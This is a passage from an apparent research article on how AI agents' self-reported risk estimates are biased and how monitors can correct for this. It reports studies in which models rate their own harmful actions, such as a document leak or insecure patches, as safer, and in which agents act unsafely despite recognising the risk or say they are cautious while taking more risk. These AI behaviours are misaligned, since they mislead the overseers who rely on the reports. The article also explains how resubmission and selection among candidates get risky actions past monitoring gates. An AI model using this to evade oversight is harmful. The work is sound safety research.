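| Simultaneous limit without the bias allowance | 26 of 3,697 (0.7%) | 23% | 214 |
| Simultaneous limit with the bias allowance | 2 of 3,571 (0.06%) | 26% | 176 |
| Bonferroni limit with the bias allowance | 0 of 3,275 | 32% | 158 |

With the bias allowance, the simultaneous limit removed nearly all the unsafe choices but also over 40% of the gain. The loss was this large partly because a wrong limit rarely leads to an unsafe choice. Without the bias allowance, at least one limit was wrong in about 6% of runs, but the company chose an unsafe plan in only 0.5%.

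Another rule in the comparison, fixed-sequence testing, avoids dividing the error budget. The agent puts its actions in order before seeing the test data, tests each at the full 5% error rate and stops at the first action that fails. An unsafe action can pass only if the first unsafe action on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance. Suppose the monitor allows a risk of up to 3%. With 100 runs per action, no action could pass under Bonferroni, because the limit is never below 5.2%. Under fixed-sequence testing, an action passes if it and all the actions before it caused no outages. In the simulation, the agent chose unsafe plans 4 times in 3,648 under this rule, and its average gain was 167.

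None of these rules guarantees that at most 5% of the approved options are unsafe. Suppose all ten actions have a risk of 6% and the monitor approves the chosen one if its Bonferroni limit is below 5.5%. This happens only when at least one action causes no outages, which occurs 2% of the time. The guarantee holds because an unsafe action goes ahead in only 2% of cases, but every approved action is unsafe. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a variant where the method kept the status quo 98% of the time. It chose an unsafe plan in only 0.3% of all runs, but in 7 of the 54 runs where it did not keep the status quo.

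Conditional coverage doesn't solve this, because approving only actions with low limits selects for errors a second time. To estimate the share of approved actions that are unsafe, the monitor also needs the rate of unsafe actions among those the agent proposes, which is the kind of prior information that Bayesian estimates use.

### How much the correction changes benchmark scores

Public rankings of language models, where developers compare many models on the same few hundred tasks, show how large the problem is in practice. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* how much the top score was inflated on 14 benchmarks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks.

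Their method ranks the models again on a smaller random set of tasks from the benchmark and records how far the new winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. It repeats this thousands of times, averages the excess, and scales the average down because the full benchmark has more tasks. The sets are smaller than the benchmark because the usual bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, can fail when models are nearly tied. Each drawn task includes every model's result, so the method preserves the errors the models share.

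SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The data covered 173 models and 500 tasks. The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, which the correction reduced to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The correction is modest for 173 candidates, since a score near 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. The models' errors probably overlap a good deal because they all faced the same tasks, and many models were too weak to compete for first place.

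Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, it reduced the bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The method corrects an estimate but does not give an upper limit, and some inflation remains after the correction.

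Developers also use benchmark questions to tune the instructions they give a model, which adds another selection. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to report results after such tuning. The developer ends the search, freezes a shortlist of instructions and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two. One part sets each instruction's weight, and the other measures performance. The method produces confidence intervals that account for both steps.

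These intervals describe a rule that picks an instruction at random according to the weights, not the single best instruction. The main experiments used weights proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1. An instruction that scores 0.8 then gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 0.7, so the result is close to an average over the shortlist. If an agent reported risk this way, a monitor could mistake the average risk of the candidates for the risk of the action it is about to approve.

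### What still holds for a real agent

All these methods assume a known list of candidates, and most assume a known selection rule. A language-model agent may provide neither.

If the agent didn't log its candidates, no limit below 100% is valid for every possible number of them, since with enough candidates one will pass any test by luck. But the monitor may be able to put an upper bound on the number. If the computing records show 5,000 simulated runs, the agent can have tested at most 50 separate batches of 100, and the Bonferroni limit for a chosen action with no outages in its batch is 6.7%. The bound has to include repeated tests of the same action. Without a bound, the monitor can still get a valid limit from fresh runs of the chosen action.

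**The agent keeps inventing new actions.** If it tests each new action with new runs, it can divide the error budget in advance without knowing when it will stop. For example, it can give the k-th action an error rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these rates never add up to more than 5%. After no outages in 100 runs, the upper limit on the outage risk is 7.4% for the tenth action and 11.5% for the hundredth.

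If the agent instead repeatedly improves its actions using the same test scenarios, counting the attempts is not enough, because each new action depends on how the earlier ones did in those scenarios. Kim and colleagues require a finite set of candidates generated without the data behind the limits, and the shortlist method for tuned instructions has the same restriction. An agent can comply by freezing its shortlist and then testing it on new scenarios. Otherwise, the monitor has to count everything the agent could have tried. If an action consists of 20 on-or-off settings, there are about a million possibilities, and the upper limit on outage risk after 100 independently drawn scenarios with no outages is 15.5%.

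When the selection rule is unknown, Bonferroni limits still hold because they apply to all candidates at once. The conditional and hybrid methods don't, because they require knowing which other results would have led to the same choice. Randomised selection requires exact selection probabilities, which can't be determined from a language model's deliberation. A separate program could make the random choice using the agent's estimates, as long as the agent can't repeat the draw until it gets the action it wants.

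In multi-step tasks, the selection rule may be a learned policy. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (Wei, 2026) shows that ordinary intervals for the value of the best policy can fail when different policies tie for best. Wei's fallback is again a simultaneous region that covers all the policies being compared, but it is approximate and relies on large samples.

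All these limits allow for chance, but not for a simulator that is wrong in the same direction every time. The earlier simulator, which missed three outages in four, made a true risk of 2% look like 0.5%. With 100 runs for each of ten actions, the Bonferroni limit for the chosen action is nearly always 5.2%, which is still above the true risk. With 1,000 runs each, the chosen action will typically show between one and three outages, and its limit falls to between 0.7% and 1.1%. That is below the true risk, so the extra testing has made the limit invalid.

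Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation where the effects of payments followed passengers' trips to distant parts of the city, while their method assumed that payments affected only neighbouring zones. More than half of the plans the method chose were unsafe. A check for unexplained patterns in the data reduced the share to 40%. In two other variants where the method used the wrong map of effects, unsafe choices became more common with more data.

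If the monitor can bound the systematic error, it can include the bound in the limit. For example, if the simulator is known to catch at least one outage in four, the monitor would multiply the 5.2% by four and use a limit of 21%. Without such a bound, the guarantee covers only the risk in the simulator.

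## How accurately language-model agents rate their own actions

In the running example, the agent estimates risk by dividing the number of outages by the number of runs, so anyone can work out how far off the estimate is likely to be. A language-model agent is usually asked how risky an action is and writes a number or a label as it would any other text, and it may not have run anything first. An answer of "2%" could be based on a close reading of the code, on similar cases in the training data, or on little more than 2% being a common answer, and the monitor can't tell which from the figure alone.

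A language model's risk rating for its own action lacks most of the inputs that the earlier corrections need. Often the monitor can't count the candidates, because the model wrote one action straight away or considered a few alternatives without recording them. The monitor also has no number of runs from which to calculate the noise, and asking the model repeatedly doesn't reveal errors it makes every time. The monitor therefore has to compare the model's ratings with actual outcomes, and researchers who have done this found several faults besides selection bias.

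### A risk label that decides who gets asked

OpenHands is a framework for building agents that write and run software. According to its *Security* page, developers can switch on an analyser that adds a required field, `security_risk`, to every tool that can change something. The model fills in this field as it writes the command, and no second model call checks the label. In the page's example, the model writes a command that deletes a cache folder and labels the command HIGH.

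| Label | Typical actions | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | Reading or searching files | Runs at once |
| MEDIUM | Editing files, calling online services | Runs at once |
| HIGH | Deleting files, system commands | Waits for the user |
| UNKNOWN | Complex or ambiguous commands | Waits for the user |

By default, then, a person sees an action before it runs if the model that proposed it rates it HIGH rather than MEDIUM. A developer can instead require approval for actions rated MEDIUM or higher, for every action, or for none. The label mostly describes the type of operation and isn't a probability, so a file edit with a 2% chance of causing an outage and one with a 50% chance could both be rated MEDIUM.

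The accompanying guide, OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation*, warns that the model can be manipulated. It offers rule-based checks for known dangerous patterns, which a developer can combine with the model's label by taking the highest rating. The guide also describes the model-based analyser as using a separate model. This seems inconsistent with a field that the acting model fills in, so a developer who wants that separation should check which model assigns the label. One sample test in the guide tells the agent to print "hello world" and mark the command as high risk. The test makes sense only if the wording of a request can affect the label, as well as the danger of the command.

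When a user rejects an action, the guide suggests telling the agent to try a safer approach. The agent then writes a new action with a new label, and this can repeat until the user accepts a label. This process can create a selection bias even if the agent never compared any candidates.

### More lenient ratings for the model's own work

Suppose a coding agent writes a patch (a set of changes to a program) and the user then asks whether the patch is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often give a more favourable answer here than they give about the same patch in a new conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with three formats:

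- **Baseline:** a user's message in a new conversation presents the action, and the model rates it.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the action and rates it in a single reply.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as its own. In OpenHands, the model writes a command and its risk label together, which resembles the same-turn format. Khullar and colleagues did not test OpenHands.

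Their clearest figures concern code correctness. The models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated them from 0 to 10, and the official tests showed which patches worked. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked working patch is rated higher than a randomly picked failing one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For patches by GPT-5, it was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches. An equal rise in every rating would have left it unchanged.

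To test safety judgements, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that told the model to write something insecure. They kept only the patches where the model complied, then asked it whether each patch should be approved. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the model's own work. All the patches were insecure, so the result shows that the model missed more dangers in work presented as its own, but not how it would rate safe code.

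In a simulated office where the model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but 0 when the leak was its own. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Khullar and colleagues also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

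The bias was usually strongest when a model rated something it had written itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the self-attributing formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other people's code may therefore miss the bias, and get worse results once the agent monitors itself. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, typically changing its rating by less than half a point out of ten.

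Stated authorship does affect models' answers in some other tasks. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their own answer. They abandoned the answer an average of 7.1 percentage points more often when told that the argument came from one of their own earlier sessions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to keep an earlier answer that it could see, but not when told that another model had given it. Both experiments measured changes of answer rather than ratings of risk, so they don't contradict the patch results, but they make it unsafe to assume that a statement about authorship never affects a judgement.

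The study is limited in that only the code-correctness tasks had an objective right answer. The tasks were also short, and Khullar and colleagues did not test long jobs with many steps, where an agent may have summarised or lost its earlier work. The effect reversed for most models on a set of essays they had not written. Seven of the ten judged an essay more harshly when it appeared as their own, by up to 2.4 points, and the other three judged it more leniently. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in newer ones is an open question.

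### Why this is a different bias from selection

Khullar and colleagues held the action fixed and changed only the conversation around it. Selection bias can't produce the gap between the two ratings, because both are of the same patch, which existed before either rating was made.

Each bias can occur alone. An agent that considers only one action has no selection bias, but it may still rate that action too leniently afterwards. An agent that rates ten candidate actions, each in a new conversation, and takes the lowest risk rating avoids most self-attribution bias but has the full selection bias. Rating the chosen action again in a new conversation should deal with self-attribution bias, but it removes selection bias only to the extent that the model's errors vary between conversations.

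### Knowing a danger and spotting it at work

A model can also misjudge an action because it doesn't connect the action with a danger it would recognise in the abstract. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built three tests from 328 records of simulated agents doing something risky. In one type of record, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important.

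| Test | What the model has to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Call a short description of the action risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | Call the full record of the action risky | 60% to 88%, average 78% |
| Execution | Continue from just before the risky step, safely | 5% to 26%, average 13% |

The gap between identification and execution was not clearly smaller in more capable models or in DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

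Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have scored 100%. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already gone wrong, and agents passed the execution test only if a model acting as judge gave them the highest possible safety score. The 13% therefore doesn't measure how often agents behave safely in general. The drop from 98% to 78% is more informative for a monitor, because models in those tests answered the same kind of question about the same events, and the main difference was how much detail surrounded them.

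Tang and colleagues used this gap to build a check. One copy of the model rewrites the agent's proposed action as a short general description, and another copy judges the description and sends the action back if it looks risky. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 69%. The agent keeps revising until the checker accepts or it reaches a limit, so the checker's final approval is also subject to selection bias. The 69% pass rate doesn't depend on that approval, because a separate evaluator scored the actions.

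Newer models do better, but a gap remains between recognising a risk and avoiding it. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stopped 20 models at a critical moment in a task and had them write their next thought and action, in 1,249 variations of 157 scenarios. The strongest models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where they could fulfil the request safely, and in 27% to 40% of cases where they could not. Models that spelled out the danger in their reasoning usually acted more safely, but Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely about half the time after describing the likely consequences. Unsafe actions most commonly occurred when a model missed the risk and carried out the request.

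When Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios so that nobody could intercept the action before it took effect, 45 of the 86 responses that had been safe became unsafe. A panel of three models produced all the safety and risk-recognition labels. In a validation test, a larger panel's labels matched human judgements 79% of the time for safety and 68% for risk recognition, so the findings about recognition are less certain.

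A model can correctly judge that an action should be blocked and still favour taking it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity during judging could still tell safe from unsafe actions during acting, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 at the best layers. This is evidence against the explanation that the models lose information about the danger when they turn from judging to acting.

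The models' verdicts were only weakly connected to their choices. Chen and colleagues altered the models' internal activity in a way that reliably pushed the verdict towards "block". At the standard strength, this change affected the choice of action only 1% to 4% as much as a change aimed directly at the choice. In one model, however, a change that flipped the written verdict strongly shifted the later action. Even so, a model may correctly label an action HIGH and still choose it. In OpenHands, the confirmation policy, which is outside the model, stops the action.

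### Agents that expect to succeed

Overconfidence is a more general fault that appears even when the model hasn't chosen among candidates and the conversation doesn't credit it with the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then inspected each finished patch and estimated the probability that it worked. Other agents made their estimates before the work began, using only the task and the existing code.

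| Model | Actual success | Predicted success, finished patch | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The Gemini agents put the chance of failure at 23% when it was 78%. A failed patch may do no harm, so these figures don't apply directly to estimates of damage.

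Seeing the finished patch did not help the agents tell success from failure and may have made them worse at it, although with 100 tasks none of the differences was statistically significant. In one case where the patch failed, the agent that had seen only the task put the chance of success at 45% because a crucial setting would be hard to guess, while the agent that reviewed the patch found the code plausible and put it at 82%. Estimates made partway through usually fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much for patches that succeeded as for those that failed.

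Telling the reviewer to look for bugs shrank the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates improved only because its confidence fell in general, and Kaddour and colleagues could get more accurate estimates by rescaling the original ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failing patches than for passing ones, which suggests that the reviewers had found real problems, but the evidence for this is weak.

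A second model's opinion was only partly independent. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those unanimous predictions were right. Favouritism towards their own patches doesn't explain the overconfidence, because GPT and Gemini were both overconfident in every condition. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than another model's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Each task had only one patch per model, so the overconfidence did not come from selecting among patches.

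### Reported caution and actual risk-taking

A monitor might ask an agent how cautious it is in general instead of asking about each action. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answer is closely related to behaviour in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured behaviour with two gambling games, in which a player can keep turning cards or pumping a balloon for more reward at a growing risk of loss. They measured self-reports with two questionnaires, one on personality and one on willingness to take risks.

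Kocielnik and colleagues then added a fixed pattern, called a direction, to the model's internal activity. Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the gambling in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own gambling decisions changed the gambling in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaire answers. Instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game seemed to affect both, but only 32% of the effect on gambling remained once they removed surface cues, such as wording about larger quantities.

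The directions that changed self-reports were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour, so a push along one produced little movement along the other. By combining them, the researchers made a model report more caution while gambling more, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts. The separation wasn't complete, because both outputs depended on some shared processing later in the network.

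This experiment shows that reported and actual risk-taking can differ under deliberate tampering, but not how often they differ in normal use. The games involved single decisions, and a personality questionnaire is very different from a rating of one specific command. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides a weaker hint from a larger model. In that study, pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents shared the gains and losses of a risky game, and how they divided credit and blame barely predicted how far they compromised with their partners.

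Asking an agent to explain its rating is not a dependable check on that rating. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged an author's age from a text, then explained their judgements after learning the right answer. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". Yet the stereotype affected its judgements more than those of any other model.

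### Training for more accurate reports

Developers can train a model to predict how its tasks will turn out. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that plays text-based household games. At every step, the model states its confidence c that the whole attempt will succeed. Once the outcome Y is known (1 for success, 0 for failure), the model earns

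reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p and the model states a confidence of c, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. With a 20% chance of success, the average reward is 0.84 if the model states 20% and 0.48 if it states 80%. Other terms in the reward kept the stated confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1.

The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this came from a drop in average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which brought it closer to the share of steps that belonged to a successful attempt, about 6%. An agent that always stated 6% would have had almost no gap, but its ratings could not have distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. The AUROC over the first three steps is better evidence of improvement because it measures how well the ratings make that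 distinction. It rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

Hathidara then separated two skills that this figure combines: recognising which tasks are hard, and recognising which attempts at a given task are going well. Training mainly improved the model's ability to recognise hard tasks. For attempts at the same task, the AUROC did not clearly change; it was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after. In a second game, the trained model was better at comparing attempts during the first few steps, but not over the whole attempt.

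The distinction matters when an agent chooses among several candidate actions, because they all belong to the same task. A model that has learned only which tasks are dangerous can give the monitor a useful warning and still be poor at finding the safest of its ten options. A model that is well calibrated on average may also be miscalibrated on the actions it chooses. Over all steps, the trained models were overconfident in the group where they expressed the most confidence, and a rule that picks the action with the highest confidence would select from that group.

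Other training aims to make models honest about what they have done. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models can report that a user's suggestion influenced their answer. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5, mostly because they didn't mention suggestions that had influenced them. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86 without clearly making its answers less accurate.

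OpenAI has trained models to write a confession after the main answer, rewarding honesty in the confession regardless of how good the answer was. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes this work and proposes going further by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off during the main task, so that training the reporter can't change how the model does that task. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to admit factual mistakes and found that they also became more likely to admit hidden goals when questioned.

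A model confesses immediately after doing its own work, the arrangement that produces self-attribution bias. The training may counteract this bias, but these results don't show whether it does. Honesty training can't remove selection bias, because honest agents show it too.

### An experiment that would separate the biases

When an agent's reported risk turns out to be too low, the cause could be general overconfidence, selection, self-attribution or a mixture. An experiment could measure each of them on the same set of tasks:

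1. The agent writes ten candidate actions for each task, and the researchers log them all.
2. The model scores every candidate in its own new conversation, and the agent chooses the one with the lowest score.
3. The model scores the chosen action again in another new conversation, with exactly the same prompt.
4. The model also scores it in the agent's original conversation, where the action appears as the agent's own.
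5. The researchers run all the candidates in a sandbox and record how often each one causes harm.

The table gives invented averages for a case in which every candidate has a true risk of 2%.

| Measurement | Average |
|---|---|
| Harm observed, all candidates | 2.0% |
| First score, all candidates | 1.5% |
| First score, chosen action | 0.6% |
| Second score, chosen action, new conversation | 1.1% |
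| Score in the agent's own conversation, chosen action | 0.8% |

The risk scores for all candidate actions are 0.5 points too low, which is general overconfidence. The chosen action's score rises by 0.5 points when the model scores it again, so chance errors that did not recur had lowered the first score by that amount. The second score is still 0.9 points too low, which is 0.4 more than general overconfidence explains. Those 0.4 points come from errors that helped the action win and then recurred. Both the chance errors and the recurring errors are selection bias. The score drops by 0.3 points in the agent's own conversation because of self-attribution.

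The total error is 1.4 points (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4) if the agent reports its first score and 1.2 points (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) if it reports the score from its own conversation.

In this example, the score rises from 0.6% before the choice to 0.8% afterwards because losing the lucky error raises it by more than self-attribution lowers it. Comparing only these two scores could mislead, because the agent would appear to have become more cautious about its own action. The extra score in a new conversation is needed to separate the two effects.

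If the model's settings make it give the same answer every time, the second score will equal the first, and all the selection bias will look like recurring error. The agent also has to write the candidates itself, because self-attribution tends to weaken when it rates others' work. Rare harm takes many runs to measure. Estimating an average risk of 2% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,900 independent runs, so failed software tests would be an easier outcome to start with.

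No published study appears to have done all of this. Khullar and colleagues came close with multiple-choice questions, where a model rated every option, chose one and then rated them all again. They tested whether the chosen option's rating rose more than the others', which can reveal favouritism, but they did not account for the fall expected when an option whose first rating was too high by chance is rated again. Kaddour and colleagues compared ratings with outcomes but had only one patch per task. Hu and Tang had several candidates, a real choice among them and fresh results to check it against, but their scores came from test questions, not from a model's ratings of its own work.

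## Using reported risk to approve or block actions

When a monitor compares a reported risk with an approval threshold, any bias in the report affects which actions go ahead. In the earlier calculations, the monitor approved only reports below 1%, so an action tested in 100 runs had to show no outages. Suppose the monitor also accepts a report of exactly 1%, which allows one outage. An action with a true risk of 2% then passes about 40% of the time. If the agent tests ten such actions and submits the one with the fewest outages, the monitor blocks it only when all ten have at least two outages. This happens in 0.6% of cases (0.597^10), so the monitor approves the submitted action 99% of the time.

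| True risk of every action | Approved, one action tested | Approved, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 100% |
| 2% | 40% | 99% |
| 3% | 19% | 89% |
| 5% | 4% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The threshold still stops very dangerous actions. When the agent tests one action, the monitor is as likely to approve it as to block it if the true risk is 1.7%. When the agent tests ten, this rises to 4.3%. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because with 100 runs the only stricter rule is to require no outages. If ten actions each have a 2% risk, the one with the fewest outages passes that rule 76% of the time.

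### The satisficer's curse

A threshold biases the reports that pass it, even if the agent never compares candidates. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) describes the overvaluation that occurs whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold. A satisficer takes an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Marks considers this curse more general than the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. With risk, actions are accepted because their estimates fall below a threshold, so the accepted estimates tend to be too low.

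The filter itself causes the bias, as it does with the rewrites that a self-improvement loop accepts, because removing the high estimates lowers the average of the rest. For a single action with a true risk of 2%, the blocked reports average 2.9% and the approved ones average 0.67%, a third of the true risk. The bias disappears only if the estimates have no noise or the threshold never blocks anything.

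A biased threshold can still be useful. If the true risks follow the Beta(2, 98) distribution used earlier, the average risk is 2%, and the monitor approves about half of the actions. The approved actions have an average risk of 1.25%, so the threshold reduces risk. But their reported risks average 0.5%, which makes the reduction look twice as large as it is.

Revising and resubmitting adds to the bias. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent may change it, run 100 new simulations and submit it again. If the changes leave the true risk at 2%, the agent has a 64% chance of approval within two submissions, 92% within five and 99% within ten, the same as for the best of ten. Some revisions make an action safer, but eventual approval is weak evidence that they did.

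Resubmission also makes it hard to judge the monitor by its past error rates. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that approve or block the actions of language-model agents. The usual error rates are the share of harmful proposals a gate misses and the share of harmless ones it blocks, measured on a fixed set of proposals. Ray shows that these rates may not describe how the gate performs in use once blocking changes what the agent proposes next. For example, a gate that misses 5% of harmful proposals will let at least one through 40% of the time if the agent gets ten attempts and the gate's errors are independent. If the gate gives the same result on every attempt, the figure stays at 5%. If the agent learns from each refusal what the gate blocks, the figure could be well above 40%.

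Ray also describes how to use known harmful proposals to set the cut-off so that the miss rate has a guaranteed limit. With too few examples, the only rule that meets the guarantee may be to block everything, as happens with fewer than 19 examples when the limit is 5%. The guarantee assumes that later harmful proposals resemble the examples, which is doubtful when an agent is revising its proposals to get past the gate.

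### A procedure for the monitor

1. Record every candidate and the selection rule. The software that runs the agent should keep this log, and it should include repeated tests and rejected submissions.
2. Get a risk estimate that the agent did not use to choose. New runs made after the choice are best. If a language model does the rating, it should do so in a new conversation, to avoid self-attribution bias.
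3. Calculate an upper limit on the risk. An ordinary limit is enough for fresh runs, but a limit based on the agent's own tests has to allow for the number of candidates.
4. Approve the action if the upper limit is acceptable, block it if the evidence clearly shows too much risk, and send other cases, together with the log, to a person for review.
5. Compare the reports with what happens when approved actions run.

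Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1%. The monitor needs at least 299 fresh runs, because with fewer, the 95% upper limit on the risk is above 1% even if there are no outages. With 299 runs, it approves the action if there are no outages, sends it to review if there are one to six, and blocks it if there are seven or more. An action with a 1% risk would produce seven or more outages only 3% of the time.

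| True risk of the chosen action | Approved | Sent to review | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 61% | 39% |
| 5% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

These figures don't depend on how many candidates the agent tried. The 2% action that passed the simple threshold 99% of the time now passes once in about 400 attempts. The drawback is the number of actions sent for review, including a quarter of the very safe ones. With 473 runs the monitor could allow one outage, and it would approve 92% of actions with a 0.1% risk. But it has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs after a failed check gives the action another chance to pass.

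### Tests that miss the dangerous cases

The procedure works only if the fresh tests cover the ways an action can fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied what happens when they don't. They had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that must check for permission before acting. Every program started out correct, and in the main condition the models had to make it use fewer resources without weakening any rule. In each generation, the current program was compared with two rewrites, and of those that passed the tests, the one that used the fewest resources went into use.

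The full test set had 24 tests, three in each of eight categories. For the first three generations, programs had to pass only 12 of them, from four categories. The omitted categories included changes of permission between requests. In one type of task, asking the user for consent used 12 units and acting used one, so a program could save many units by asking once and reusing the answer. This is unsafe if the user has since withdrawn consent.

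By the third generation, the selected programs in this task cost 71% less to run, but only 11 of 72 were safe. Of 61 switches from a safe program to an unsafe one, 60 cut the running cost. The selection rule therefore favoured programs that skipped a necessary check, as long as they passed the tests.

From the fourth generation on, programs had to pass all 24 tests. Yet 48 of the 72 were still unsafe at the end of the 12 generations, because the current program stayed in use if it and both rewrites failed. Across all four types of task, 65 of 288 final programs were unsafe. When the full test set applied from the start, none of the 288 final programs was unsafe, and running costs still fell by 43%.

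Zhang and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the monitor drew K of the 24 tests at random. A program that fails f of the 24 passes all K with probability

C(24 − f, K) / C(24, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A program that fails the three tests in one category passes 12 random tests 11% of the time. With a fixed set of 12 tests from four categories, it passes every time if its fault lies in one of the other four. Random tests are therefore much safer than a fixed half, but they don't prevent selection bias. If the agent has eight candidates, each unsafe in a different category, at least one of them passes the 12 random tests 69% of the time.

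A program that passes every test can become unsafe if the rules later change. In another experiment, permission began to depend on a condition that none of the original tests covered, and 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised under the full tests became unsafe. In a related study of 48 searches that kept an archive of past programs, selecting by the old scores left an unsafe program in use in 22 searches, although each of those archives contained a correct one. Updating the scores fixed all 22 on the expanded tests, but three of the 48 selected programs were unsafe on new combinations of events. A monitor should therefore retest approved actions when the service changes and have a safe default, such as pausing, if nothing passes.

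More candidates or a better selection rule can't make up for uninformative tests. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared ways of picking a correct program from a set of generated candidates on four coding benchmarks. Even with the best possible use of the test results, the share of tasks solved was 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points lower than the share with a correct program among the candidates. On the worst of the four benchmarks, correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically in the tests.

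### Blocked actions have no outcome

The last step of the procedure can reveal bias in the reports of approved actions. In the Beta(2, 98) example, the reports predict five outages per 1,000 approved actions, but between 12 and 13 occur on average. The difference would probably be detectable after 1,000 actions. After 100, the predicted number would be half an outage and the actual number one or two, which is too few to show bias.

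Reported risk can't be compared with outcomes for blocked actions, because nobody learns whether they would have caused an outage. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. It also cites findings that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy for applicants in general.

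Learning only from approved cases can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the decision-maker accepts only one kind of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Retraining on these cases pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed because no observed case contradicts it. A monitor that updates its trust in an agent using only approved actions could drift similarly.

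Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, works out what can be learned about expected shortfall from such records. The losses are a predictor's errors, such as forecasting that a borrower will repay a loan when the borrower won't. Suppose outcomes are known for a quarter of all cases, and half of these ended badly. One predictor always forecasts a bad outcome and another always forecasts a good one, so each is wrong in half of the observed cases. If all the hidden cases would have ended well, the average loss in the worst half of all cases is 1 for the first predictor and 0.25 for the second. If they would all have ended badly, the figures are reversed. More records of the same kind would never settle which predictor has the lower tail risk.

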